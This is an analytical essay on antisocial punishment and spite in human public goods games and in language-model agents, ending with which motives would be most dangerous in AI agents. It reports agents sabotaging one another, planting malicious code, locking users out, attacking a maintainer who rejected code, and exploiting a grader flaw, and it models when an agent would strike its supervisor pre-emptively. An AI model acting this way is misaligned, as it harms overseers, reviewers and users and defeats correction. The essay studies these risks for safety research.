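A comparison in Raihani and Bshary's review indicates more clearly which motive varies. In a theft game similar to Bone and Raihani's, people in the United States seldom punished a partner who hadn't stolen. People in India punished more overall, and they punished innocent partners about as much as thieves unless the theft had left the victim with less money than the thief.

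Revenge and fear are unlikely to explain the difference, because an innocent partner in this game has done nothing to avenge and can't punish anyone. Resentment seems unlikely too, because not stealing isn't especially generous. Spite is therefore the most plausible motive, although participants in the two countries might also have differed in how well they understood the game.

Antisocial punishment also varies within India, so a national average can hide local differences. Bryson and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Lamba and Mace of villages of the Pahari Korwa, a small ethnic group. There was less antisocial punishment in villages where more people from other groups lived. Bryson and colleagues suggest that having outsiders nearby made the players see each other as allies. The villages may have differed in other ways, but all the players were Pahari Korwa from India, so differences between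 nations can't explain the result.

Students are a narrow basis for conclusions about whole societies. The 16-city study represents Greece with 44 undergraduates in Athens, and it uses survey answers from the general population to explain how students behave. Choosing similar students everywhere also leaves out most people in each country. Small payments may also affect how students play. Belianin's students earned about $8.50 on average, and he suggests that some wealthy students in Moscow may have cared more about winning than about the money.

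People in different societies may also use the same fine for different purposes. In a 2024 review of how societies enforce norms, Catherine Molho and co-authors distinguish revenge by victims from punishment by third parties and by institutions. Players in a public goods game have only one kind of fine for all three.

Weber, Schulz, Beranek and colleagues designed newer public goods experiments in four countries to study both how people punish and what they expect from each other, which could help tell the motives apart. If people in two countries punish cooperators at different rates but expect the same number of fines, pre-emptive retaliation can't easily explain the difference.

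## What have language-model agents done when they could punish cooperators?

Researchers can also have large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the public goods game. Each player, or agent, is usually a separate copy of a model. Researchers explain the rules and ask for a contribution in one prompt, and ask for fines in another.

All of an agent's information about the game in progress is in its prompts, so researchers can check exactly what it could have responded to, an advantage over experiments with people. They know less about what the model learned in training. Its training text may include papers on antisocial punishment, so an agent that punishes cooperators could be imitating the participants in those papers.

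### The 16-city game with Qwen models

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the 16-city game with publicly downloadable Qwen 2.5 models ranging in size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four copies of the same model played ten rounds together.

Teo estimated the targeting slope for each model. To look for revenge, Teo also correlated the punishment agents received in one round with the punishment they gave in the next. The last column of the table shows by how many tokens the final-round contribution changed when agents could punish.

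| Parameters | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round one | Retaliation correlation | Change in final contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.51 |

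In the earlier example, A gave 16 tokens more than D. A would receive about ten more units of punishment than D at the 1.5-billion-parameter model's slope, and four fewer at the largest model's slope. The slopes don't rise or fall steadily with model size.

A positive slope isn't quite the same as antisocial punishment, because the slope would also rise if A fined B. Teo doesn't report how many fines went to agents who had given at least as much as the punisher.

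Contributions ended slightly lower when agents could punish than when they couldn't. Teo contrasts this with an increase of about 12 tokens among people, but that is a high benchmark, since people's contributions didn't rise in cities such as Athens and Riyadh either.

Teo concludes that the agents who punished high contributors did so by reflex, targeting the most conspicuous giver regardless of what had happened before. The evidence is that the retaliation correlations are close to zero and two of the slopes are already above 1 in round one.

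### Could these agents have taken revenge?

Teo reports reproducing every prompt exactly in the appendix. The punishment prompt lists what the agent and each of the others contributed that round, and how much a punishment point costs the punisher and takes from the target. It also includes a statement that the others won't know who punished them, but doesn't mention any punishment the agent has received.

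An agent can't avenge a fine it doesn't know about. The retaliation correlation would therefore be near zero even for a model that always retaliated when it could, so a near-zero correlation isn't evidence against revenge.

Agents might have been able to infer that they had been fined. The prompt for each contribution decision lists their earnings from earlier rounds. If fines were subtracted from those earnings, and if agents could still see that prompt when deciding whom to punish, they could work out that they had earned less than the contributions alone would have given them. Neither condition is clear from the appendix, and a small model might not attempt the calculation.

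The design also gives agents little reason to retaliate in advance. The punishment prompt doesn't mention that the other agents can punish too, and the printed contribution prompts don't mention fines.

The first-round slopes are better evidence, because revenge can't explain why the 1.5-billion and 14-billion models already punished high contributors more in round one. But the 7-billion model, which had the second-steepest slope overall, punished high contributors less in that round. Teo's statement that the antisocial pattern was present from the start in the models where it was strongest is therefore true of only two of the three.

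Revenge and growing resentment are not natural explanations for a slope that starts negative and turns positive when the agent's punishment prompt contains no history, though the same slope in a person might suggest either one.

Agents can respond to provocation. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents repeatedly choose quantities, and each does better when the other's quantity is low. When the experimenters raised the opponent's quantity to 5.625, the agent chose 5. After the opponent's quantity dropped to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75.

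The paper describes this as retaliation followed by forgiveness. But under its profit formula, an agent maximizing only its own profit would choose about 4.7 against 5.625. Most of the increase from 3.75 to 5 therefore raised the agent's profit, and only the last 0.3 lowered it.

Experimenters could isolate revenge more easily in agents than in people. They could show two identical copies of a model the same contributions, tell only one that it had lost nine tokens to fines in the previous round, and repeat the comparison hundreds of times. Researchers studying people have to compare different players or different rounds, and a player's mood and circumstances may change between rounds.

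### How reliable are the slopes?

Teo gives no margins of error for the slopes. The standard error of a simple regression slope is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $s$ is the standard deviation of the contributions and $\sigma$ is how far the punishments typically stray from the fitted line. Suppose $\sigma$ is 5 points and 96 agents play, the number in each of Teo's settings. If contributions have a standard deviation of 5 tokens, the standard error is about 0.1. If they have a standard deviation of 1 token, it is about 0.5, and a slope of 0.54 in either direction could easily be chance.

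This matters because Teo found that copies of the same model tend to contribute about the same amount. The first-round slopes are also based on only a tenth of the rounds, so they are probably the least certain numbers in the table.

As with the human data, pooling different groups could create a false pattern. Suppose every agent in one group gives 8 tokens and receives 3 points, while every agent in another gives 16 and receives 9. The slope across both groups is $6/8 = 0.75$, although nobody in either group singled out a higher contributor. Teo doesn't describe any adjustment for differences between groups.

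Another problem is that a program converted the agents' text answers into numbers, and recorded the punishment as zero when it couldn't find a number. Teo accepts that this makes total punishment look too low, but argues that it hardly affects the slopes.

That is only partly right. If the program failed to read a random third of the answers, a true slope of 0.6 would shrink to 0.4. Random failures wouldn't turn a negative slope positive, but they could distort comparisons between models if smaller models gave more unreadable answers. Teo doesn't say how often the program failed to read an answer.

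The results also depend on wording. Teo called the fines "punishment", "deduction", "fees" or "points" without changing what they did, and reports that the slopes changed substantially. Contributions also changed substantially, with the 14-billion-parameter model ending at 10.7 tokens under "punishment" and 5.9 under "points". Under "fees", the 7-billion-parameter model ended slightly above its level without any punishment stage, so even the small drop in contributions doesn't hold under every wording.

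One explanation is that some models weren't using the points as punishment. The prompt lists three contributions, such as 14, 8 and 11, and asks for three numbers between 0 and 10. A model that tends to answer large numbers with large numbers would give more points to higher contributors. A model might also have treated the points as a reward for good behaviour, despite the instructions.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model's contributions give some reason to suspect this. When Teo told the model how much the others were contributing, it changed its own contribution by only 0.12 to 0.23 tokens for each token of theirs, compared with 0.47 to 0.70 for the largest model. It seems odd that the others' contributions would affect its giving so little but its punishment so strongly.

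Experimenters could check whether the model is following the size of the numbers by showing how much each agent kept instead of how much it contributed, so that high contributors have low numbers. If the model then punished low contributors, it was probably following the numbers. Experimenters could also make each point add three tokens to the recipient's total instead of removing three, which should change the answers of a model that understood the game.

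Teo's paper is a single-author working draft that covers one family of small, older models. Teo describes the targeting result as a secondary observation that needs replication. The result is reasonable evidence that some models can produce the same pattern as antisocial punishers, but weak evidence about why they do.

### Paying to lower another model's score

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would give up points to leave another model with fewer. Eight models each chose among four options, first with no information about the competition, then after hearing whether they were ahead or behind, and finally after seeing a choice that the experimenters said the other model had made. The next table shows one of the three sets of options.

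| Option | Model's points | Other model's points | Model's lead | Given up compared with A | Other's loss compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 4 | 2 | +2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | −1 | +2 | 4 | 8 |
| D | −3 | −5 | +2 | 8 | 12 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time. They gave up one point to take five from the other model, a better rate than punishers get in the 16-city game.

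Different motives can lead an agent to choose B, so the choice alone doesn't reveal the motive. By the earlier formulas, an agent with relative-payoff spite chooses B if it values each point of lead at more than a quarter of a point. An agent with harm-seeking spite chooses B if it values each point the other loses at more than a fifth of a point. An agent with ordinary inequality aversion also chooses B if its dislike of being behind exceeds its dislike of being ahead by more than 0.5 ($\alpha - \beta > 0.5$).

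C is more revealing because a model that moves from B to C loses three points, takes three from the other model and leaves the lead unchanged. This is equivalent to a fine at a 1:1 ratio. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe a conversation in which Qwen-3-30B started with A and switched to C after its opponent made an aggressive move. They call this spite that puts relative position ahead of the model's own score.

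But B would have given Qwen the same lead while giving up one point instead of four, so a wish to get ahead doesn't explain the choice. Harm-seeking spite doesn't explain it well either, because a player willing to give up three points to remove three should also give up four more to remove another four, which means choosing D. The switch came after a provocation, so it could have been something like revenge, or Qwen may have overlooked B.

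Llama-4-Maverick was the most destructive model overall and sometimes accepted losses to impose larger ones on its opponent. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed their choices depending on what the other model did. Grok-3-mini mostly chose actions that earned it points.

The instructions may have encouraged competition by describing an evaluation and indicating whether each model was ahead or behind. The experiment shows that some models will accept a loss to lower another's score, which makes spite a possible motive for punishing cooperators. But the opponents hadn't contributed to anything, so the experiment didn't test whether models punish cooperators.

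### Agents that mention retaliation

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) used a version of the 16-city game that allowed revenge. Their prompts showed agents the contributions and punishments from all previous rounds. Each group contained four different models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The agents explained their reasoning before each decision.

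In the first round of one game, a Mixtral agent decided not to punish anyone because punishment might "initiate a cycle of retaliation". It preferred to watch for free riding over the next few rounds. Pre-emptive retaliation starts from the same expectation that others will punish, but leads to the opposite choice.

The agent may have picked up this idea from the experiment. It had already played other games, and after each one Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson that the experimenters added to the agents' prompts. The instructions for writing those lessons included a sample warning that indiscriminate punishment creates destructive cycles.

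In another group, a Qwen agent complained in the last round that it had been heavily punished despite contributing about as much as the others, and then kept all its tokens. It gave the punishment as one reason, and added that no rounds remained in which cooperation could pay off. Withdrawing from the project in this way also reduces what the punishers earn.

Madmoun and Lahlou found something closer to punishment of cooperators when they let each agent send the group one word before playing. Average contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the tokens, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5. They report that other agents exploited and punished those who signalled a willingness to cooperate.

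We can estimate the amount of punishment from the lost earnings. With average contributions of 71% and no fines, an agent would earn $20 + 0.6 \times 14.2 = 28.5$ tokens a round, or 285 over ten rounds, so fines destroyed about 158 tokens per agent. Each point destroyed four tokens, so agents assigned about four points each per round. The same calculation gives about two points without messages.

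These estimates depend on figures that may not be reliable. In a version where the project paid much more, full cooperation should have earned each agent 800 tokens over ten rounds, but the paper reports 480. Madmoun and Lahlou also don't break down the fines by how much the target contributed. Some agents may have been fined for promising to cooperate and then contributing little.

Agents seem to punish much less when they can also reward each other. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents chose each round whether to join an institution that allowed both rewards and fines. People in a similar experiment imposed 1.66 punishments for every reward. The models' ratios ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 0.88 for a version of o3-mini that reasons at length before answering, though the experimenters ran that version only once.

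These agents gave avoiding retaliation as one reason for their decisions. But the experimenters changed the agents' labels every round, so a punished agent would have had trouble identifying its punisher. An agent that gave this reason may have expected others to retaliate against anyone, or may not have considered the label changes.

### What about newer models?

No published study appears to have measured how often the leading models of 2026 punish cooperators, although the field produces so many papers that one could easily exist. Several recent experiments come close, but most direct agents towards punishing people who behaved badly.

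In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), the prompt invites agents to sanction players "who over-extracted" from a shared resource, so an agent that follows it will not punish cooperators, whatever its other tendencies. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), agents discuss a public goods game with inspections and penalties decided by vote. One tells the group that free riders will be caught and urges the others to vote for penalties. We would expect an agent to say this in public, and a vote makes it harder to see who wanted to punish whom.

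Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, allowed punishment only of players who had failed to cooperate, but their results are still relevant to revenge. GPT-4o punished a player who had wronged it in 13 of 100 trials, and a player who had wronged somebody else in 98 of 100. A vengeful player should punish more often when it was the one wronged. DeepSeek-V3 punished in at least 90 trials in both cases, so not all models show this contrast.

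Agents also don't seem to propose costly punishment when they design rules for themselves. *Internal vs. External* (2026) had agents deliberate about the rules of their societies in 30 runs. They often proposed penalties, but always for the simulation or an overseer to administer. They never proposed that one agent should pay to reduce another's earnings, although the public goods game included that option at a 1:3 ratio. They may prefer official enforcement, or they may have proposed what sounds fair in a discussion. In either case, we can't infer how they would use a private, anonymous fine.

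The closest evidence on whether more recent models harm others at a loss to themselves comes from a study of lying. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) measured how often models broke a public promise when this reduced both their own payoff and the group's. Across six games, the average rate was 3% for GPT-5, 5% for Gemini 3 Flash, 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14% for DeepSeek-v3.2. In the public goods game, the rate was 0% for all nine models.

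Most of the harmful lies came from two of the six games, which seems to reflect difficulty with those games more than a general preference for harming others. But a model that never breaks a promise might still choose someone to harm.

Assuming that newer models behave like people would be a risky way to fill the gap. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that only one of twelve models reproduced the usual decline in contributions over a public goods game. The paper also says that costly punishment among its agents "inverts the institution it models".

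### Can an agent's written reasoning settle its motive?

Teo's agents gave only numbers, so they left no explanation of why the smaller models punished high contributors. Most of the other experiments asked agents for their reasons. If an agent writes that it fined A for making it look bad, the indirect tests that researchers use on people might seem unnecessary.

In *neuralFOMO*, Mistral-Small-3.2 also reliably chose B and justified it by fairness and mutual benefit, which Ramamoorthy and colleagues call cooperative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same choice and gave ethical reasons too, but the researchers suggest that its ethical language could mask competition. Claude had mentioned a "competitive edge" among its reasons. If researchers accept one model's explanation and doubt another's for the same behaviour, the written reasons haven't settled why the models chose B.

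Agents also make mistakes in their explanations. In one conversation, DeepSeek chose an option that would leave it with −3 points and its opponent with −4. It wrote that this would put the opponent one point ahead, when DeepSeek itself would be ahead. It added that it wanted to show it wouldn't let the other model exploit it. Based on this explanation, the choice could be read as spite, deterrence or an arithmetic mistake.

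Questionnaires are even less reliable. When Ramamoorthy and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to respond to the statement that it was hard to bear another model being more intelligent, it called the idea "infuriating" and wrote about finding weaknesses to exploit. But it was also the most modest of the eight models when comparing itself with a sibling. The first question invited it to play an envious character, and the second invited it to play a sibling. Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that models may describe emotions they don't have.

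Asking an agent for its reasons can also change how it behaves. Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of one-round public goods games when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it first reasoned through 15 steps. An agent that explains its fines may therefore punish differently from one that doesn't, and we couldn't use its explanation to understand the other agent's fines.

Written reasoning still contains some information. Madmoun and Lahlou replaced the strategic lessons in their agents' prompts with neutral advice, such as considering the options carefully. With the original lessons, 62% of the reasoning showed what they call learned pessimism, the belief that others would inevitably defect. With neutral advice, the figure was below 5%, and average payoffs rose from 153.6 to 251.1 tokens. This is consistent with the agents acting on the beliefs they wrote down, but the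 lessons could also have affected the reasoning and the behaviour separately.

Researchers can also infer preferences from choices alone. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates how much a model values its own payoff, other players' payoffs and equality. It simultaneously estimates how far ahead the model plans, how often the model repeats its last action and how often it chooses without regard to the consequences. Without these additional estimates, an analyst might mistake poor planning for selfishness, or random fines for spite.

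They found that preferences measured in simple separate tests didn't consistently predict what models did in social dilemmas, while estimates from one dilemma helped predict choices in another. A questionnaire or a single allocation task may therefore poorly predict whom an agent will punish. Their three games didn't include fines, but researchers could extend the method by fitting a model's punishment decisions at one price for punishing and predicting them at another.

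An agent's stated reason may be most useful as a prediction to test. The Mixtral agent said it held back because punishment could start a cycle of retaliation. Experimenters could show an identical copy the same contributions but tell it that nobody else could punish for the rest of the game. If the copy still refused to punish and gave some other reason, fear of retaliation probably wasn't why the original held back.

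## Which motive would be most dangerous in an AI agent?

A player in the 16-city game could take at most 30 tokens from another player in a round, but an AI agent with access to a company's computers could delete years of work or lock out its supervisors. Some of the models Teo tested punished high contributors, but no experiment has established why, so we can only ask how dangerous each motive would be if an agent had it.

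This section compares the motives by asking what stops the behaviour, whom it targets, whether it needs an unusual preference, and whether it grows with capability. The answers are mostly inferences from the experiments on people.

| Motive | What switches it off | Whom it strikes | Needs an unusual preference? | Grows with capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge | never sanctioning the agent | whoever the agent blames for a sanction | yes, unless retaliation pays as a deterrent | partly: attacks do more damage, but may hit fewer wrong targets |
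| Pre-emptive retaliation | no expected correction, or no chance that a strike would work | people and agents who enforce rules | no | yes, because strikes become likelier to work |
| Relative-payoff spite | harm that costs the agent as much as the target | rivals | yes, unless the agent's reward depends on rank | yes, if harm becomes cheaper |
| Harm-seeking spite | only a high enough price | anyone who is cheap to harm | yes | yes, if harm becomes cheaper |
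| Do-gooder derogation | no comparison with others | the best-behaved | yes, unless good conduct wins a prize | unclear |

### What spite does to a negotiation

The most detailed argument about any of these motives in AI concerns spite. It appears in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale. The paper calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This covers a general wish to harm others, vengefulness towards perceived wrongdoers, and spite towards a particular group. It therefore includes revenge that an agent values for its own sake, but not punishment meant only to change someone's behaviour.

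Two agents in a dispute usually do better by settling than by fighting, but neither knows how little the other will accept. An agent that demands more may get a better deal or start a fight. Macé and colleagues argue that spite makes a fight more likely. A spiteful agent minds the damage less because the other side suffers it too, and it values victory more because the other side is left with less.

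Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of a resource. A fight would destroy 20 units and give the remaining 80 to the winner, and each side is equally likely to win. As in the earlier formula for harm-seeking spite, $h$ is the value an agent places on each unit the other side loses.

| | Ordinary agent ($h = 0$) | Spiteful agent ($h = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an equal split | 50 | 25 |
| Average value of a fight | 40 | 20 |
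| Cost of fighting instead of splitting equally | 10 | 5 |
| Value of winning rather than losing | 80 | 120 |
| Smallest share worth accepting | 40 | 46.7 |

Two ordinary agents both prefer any split between 40–60 and 60–40 to a fight. For two spiteful agents, that range narrows to between 46.7–53.3 and 53.3–46.7, so a small misjudgement about what the other will accept is enough to start a fight.

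Macé and colleagues add that spite doesn't necessarily raise the expected losses from conflict. In the example, an opponent who knows about the spite can avoid the fight by offering 47 units instead of 40. The spiteful party then gets a better deal, and nothing is destroyed.

Concessions don't help against a spiteful agent, because it wants to cause harm for its own sake and may continue after it has won. Macé and colleagues also worry that spite could stop well-behaved AIs from forming alliances against dangerous ones. They focus on preferences because agents tend to protect their own, so an agent that is spiteful after training may stay that way.

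### Could training make an agent spiteful?

Few people want to impose large costs on others unconditionally, according to Macé and colleagues, so we need some reason to expect this in an AI. They suggest four ways it could arise:

- Spite makes threats believable. Others may give in to an agent that they think would fight at a loss.
- If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, lowering the other agents' scores helps an agent as much as raising its own.
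- An agent that learns from people may copy their habit of retaliating even when it doesn't benefit them.
- A tendency that was harmless in training may go too far elsewhere. For example, agents may learn to answer any cheating with permanent punishment. If this stops all cheating, the punishment never happens in training, and the agents never learn that it is excessive.

The second route seemed unlikely in 2023, because language models weren't being trained to compete with one another. OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents and encourages them to reach objectives together, according to its researcher Noam Brown, cited in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. A shared objective gives models no reason to harm each other, but competitive training might.

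Anderson (2026) reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic's Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, after Anthropic introduced training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and to other training specific to business. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8. Developers can therefore create or remove a readiness to threaten rivals by changing the training. But these agents needn't have been spiteful, because threatening a rival can be profitable in a contest for money.

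Macé and colleagues propose selecting agents on their own scores instead of their rank, and replacing zero-sum games in training with tasks that teach the same skills. Developers could also search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that any of this would work on an AI that turns out misaligned, because what an agent learns early in training may have little effect on its final goals.

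Removing spite could also weaken an agent's bargaining position. An opponent who knows that an agent will accept 40 units has no reason to offer 47, so an AI that shares human values might get worse deals if others saw it as less spiteful. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because opponents may not know what shaped the agent's preferences or may already have committed to a strategy. They also think their proposals would matter most where alignment has failed, and people have little reason to mind if a misaligned AI gets a worse deal. Overall, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

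Their point about opponents' ignorance also strengthens the case against spite. If opponents can't tell that an agent is spiteful, they won't offer it 47 units to avoid a fight. They may offer 42, which an ordinary agent would accept but a spiteful one would refuse. So when removing spite would forfeit few concessions, keeping it leads to more fights.

### Sadism and zeal

Later discussions distinguish spite from sadism. A sadistic agent wants others to suffer, while a spiteful one wants to frustrate their preferences, whether or not they suffer. A spiteful agent could be satisfied by ruining someone's life's work even if the victim never found out. Some willingness to hurt exploiters might protect an agent from them, but it is hard to see what purpose a wish for suffering would serve. Sadism would also be harder to appease.

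A more immediate concern is an agent that acts against people it judges to be doing wrong. In *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, hadad (2026) objects to agents that sabotage a user instead of just declining a request, for example by locking someone out of their own system or leaving files that stop other copies of the agent from completing the task. hadad reports that one AI locked someone out of their company's AI system for more than 24 hours.

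An agent like this need not enjoy harming anyone, but it has to decide who deserves to be harmed. hadad points out that an attacker could plant a file that makes an innocent user look guilty. The user might also struggle to persuade the agent of their innocence, because developers train models to hold firm when they refuse. A more capable agent would lock the user out more effectively, but wouldn't necessarily be better at judging who is guilty. hadad thinks agents should stop at refusing and leave any sanctions to the company providing the AI.

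### Striking first without a taste for harm

An agent doesn't need spite to attack the people who enforce rules. Suppose an agent is breaking a rule to finish a task, and expects its supervisor to stop it. Let $V$ be the value of finishing, $q$ the chance that the supervisor will step in, $s$ the chance that a strike would prevent this, and $c$ the cost of striking, including the risk of getting caught. Striking pays when

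$$q > \frac{c}{sV}$$

With $V = 100$, a clumsy agent that loses 20 per strike and succeeds 25% of the time should strike only if it is more than 80% sure that the supervisor will step in. For a more capable agent that loses 10 per strike and succeeds 80% of the time, the threshold is 12.5%.

Pre-emption ranks first mainly because this formula does not include the agent's attitude to the supervisor. Many goals are easier to reach if nobody can interfere, so an ordinary task could lead an agent to this motive. The agent would also target the monitors, auditors and reviewers who keep other agents honest.

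Fear of attack is easy to remove in a laboratory, where Simunovic and colleagues did it by disconnecting one player's button. But people can't make an AI safe by giving up their ability to correct it, because then nothing would restrain it. They could try either to build agents that don't mind correction, which would make $V$ small, or to make strikes less likely to work. Hidden weapons discouraged strikes in the rocket game, and monitors that an agent can't find or disable might do the same.

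The rocket game also suggests a problem for safety tests. An agent that can't disable its supervisors has no reason to try, so it could behave well in every test and still attack once it became more capable. But this is an inference from a game between equals. In the public goods experiments, free riders didn't aim most of their fines at the people most likely to fine them, so the human evidence doesn't show that fear of correction makes people attack enforcers in particular.

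The closest evidence from AI agents comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of the same Claude model each had to convert the same program to a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. They soon assumed the others were impeding them on purpose and began to sabotage one another by disabling accounts, repeatedly shutting down programs, and planting malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

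These agents had incompatible tasks and a mistaken belief about why the others were in the way, but nothing in their instructions made them want to do harm. Correcting that belief helps to explain how some of the conflicts ended. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions, cleaned up their malicious code and asked a human to step in.

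Capability had mixed effects. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, one of its strongest models, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. But Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

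We should be careful about applying this to supervisors. The agents were equals and had already got in each other's way, so some of the sabotage was closer to retaliation than pre-emption. Better understanding also might not end a conflict with a supervisor, because an agent that expects its supervisor to stop it may be right.

A whole group of AI agents could also strike pre-emptively at the same time. When people play first-strike games, some usually hold back. But Anthropic found that copies of a model tend to make the same choices, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma they all defected at the same time. If one copy concluded that it should strike first, others in the same situation might well do the same.

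### Who would sanction a vengeful agent?

An agent takes revenge only when provoked, but supervisors can't always avoid provoking it, because they sometimes have to reject bad work or shut something down.

Others are less likely to exploit an agent that takes revenge. For this reason, Macé and colleagues want agents to be able to punish, but without wanting to hurt the wrongdoer for its own sake. They accept that it is hard to tell whether an agent is punishing to deter or to hurt, and that researchers need better tests. People may also be poor models for an agent to learn from. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, which suggests that people think little about deterrence when they take revenge. People will take revenge on someone they won't meet again, and they try to match the punishment to the offence more than to prevent future harm.

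An agent's reputation for retaliation can deter honest enforcers as well as exploiters. Suppose a reviewer values keeping a piece of bad code out of a project at 10 units, but rejecting it brings a 5% chance that the agent will attack and do the reviewer 300 units of harm. The expected harm is 15 units, so a reviewer who cares only about these amounts will let the code through, and the agent will rarely have to carry out its threat.

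*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) applies a similar idea to politics by modelling a public that doesn't defend its institutions and penalises those who do. It compares this public to the loners who punish cooperators in Rand and Nowak's model. If reviewers avoided punishing vengeful agents, as Nikiforakis's cooperators did with free riders who could retaliate, rules could stop working without anyone abolishing them.

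### The agent and the maintainer

Something like this may have happened in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs. The project requires a human who understands the code to be involved in any new contribution. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes closing a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which then published a post attacking him.

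In the post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in part, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and said he had rejected the code because he felt threatened. It had looked up his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite. In a second post, it listed "Fight back" among the lessons it had learned, though it later apologised.

The attack looks like revenge because it followed a refusal and targeted the person who had refused. Shambaugh thinks the agent was also trying to shame him into accepting the code. The post ended by calling on projects to judge code on its merits, whoever or whatever wrote it, which fits an attempt to change the decision. But someone who only wanted revenge might have written the same thing to make the attack look justified.

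The agent's instructions may instead explain the attack. Its anonymous operator later came forward with the file that defined its personality, which appears in The Shamblog's fourth post on the incident. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God", told it not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it, and included the words "Don't stand down". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, but admitted that they usually answered the agent's messages about comments with "you respond, dont ask me". An agent playing this character might attack a critic without any lasting wish to hurt him.

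It's also uncertain how much the agent did on its own. Activity records in The Shamblog's third post show that the attack came eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which would be hard for a person to keep up. Shambaugh puts the chance at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. The AI Incident Database lists the post only as "allegedly" published by the agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warns that people overhype such agents, and that a social network built for them contained a lot of activity by humans posing as AI.

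Researchers could learn more by recreating the situation in a closed test. They could give copies of an agent the same personality file and the same rejection, but tell some that the decision was final and the maintainer would never review their code again. An agent that was only applying pressure would then have little reason to attack, while a vengeful agent, or one acting out a combative character, might attack anyway. Removing "Don't stand down" and similar lines from the file would help distinguish between those last two.

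Anderson reports another case, from cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 pressed an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer was an obstacle to the agent's objective, so the agent had a reason to apply pressure without any grievance. Both maintainers were targets because they could say no, which means that people who can refuse an agent are exposed even if it isn't vengeful.

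### When a better-behaved agent is a rival

An AI agent could have a practical reason for do-gooder derogation, even though the motive seems less natural in a machine, which may have no self-image to protect. Players in Pleasant and Barclay's experiment had such a reason to punish generous people when an observer was choosing a partner. Developers and customers also choose between agents, and if they prefer the most honest one, the others have a reason to make it less honest or get it removed.

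Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, summarises a Google DeepMind study in which honest and dishonest agents worked side by side. A hundred agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to solve 71 mathematical problems and were instructed not to cheat. They had solved 37 in 57 minutes when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the group "solved" the other 34, some of which were open problems.

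Nine agents used the flaw without hesitation. Another five refused at first but gave in, partly because each problem left the pool once someone had claimed it, so honest work was wasted. Twenty-four refused to cheat and tried to stop those who did, for example by warning other agents and filing reports. One of them demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats. The other 62 never noticed.

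Agents in the study couldn't punish each other, so it doesn't show whether the cheats would have punished the whistleblowers. The cheats would have had little reason to punish them as rivals, because the cheats were winning, and honest agents become rivals only if someone rewards honesty. But the cheats did have a reason to strike first, since the whistleblowers were trying to get them disqualified.

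The DeepMind researchers recommend "graduated sanctioning and conflict-resolution" for such groups. If this means letting agents punish each other, the experiments on people suggest a danger. The 24 whistleblowers could have punished the 14 cheats, but the cheats could have retaliated. It might be safer to let agents report one another and have someone outside the group impose the sanctions.

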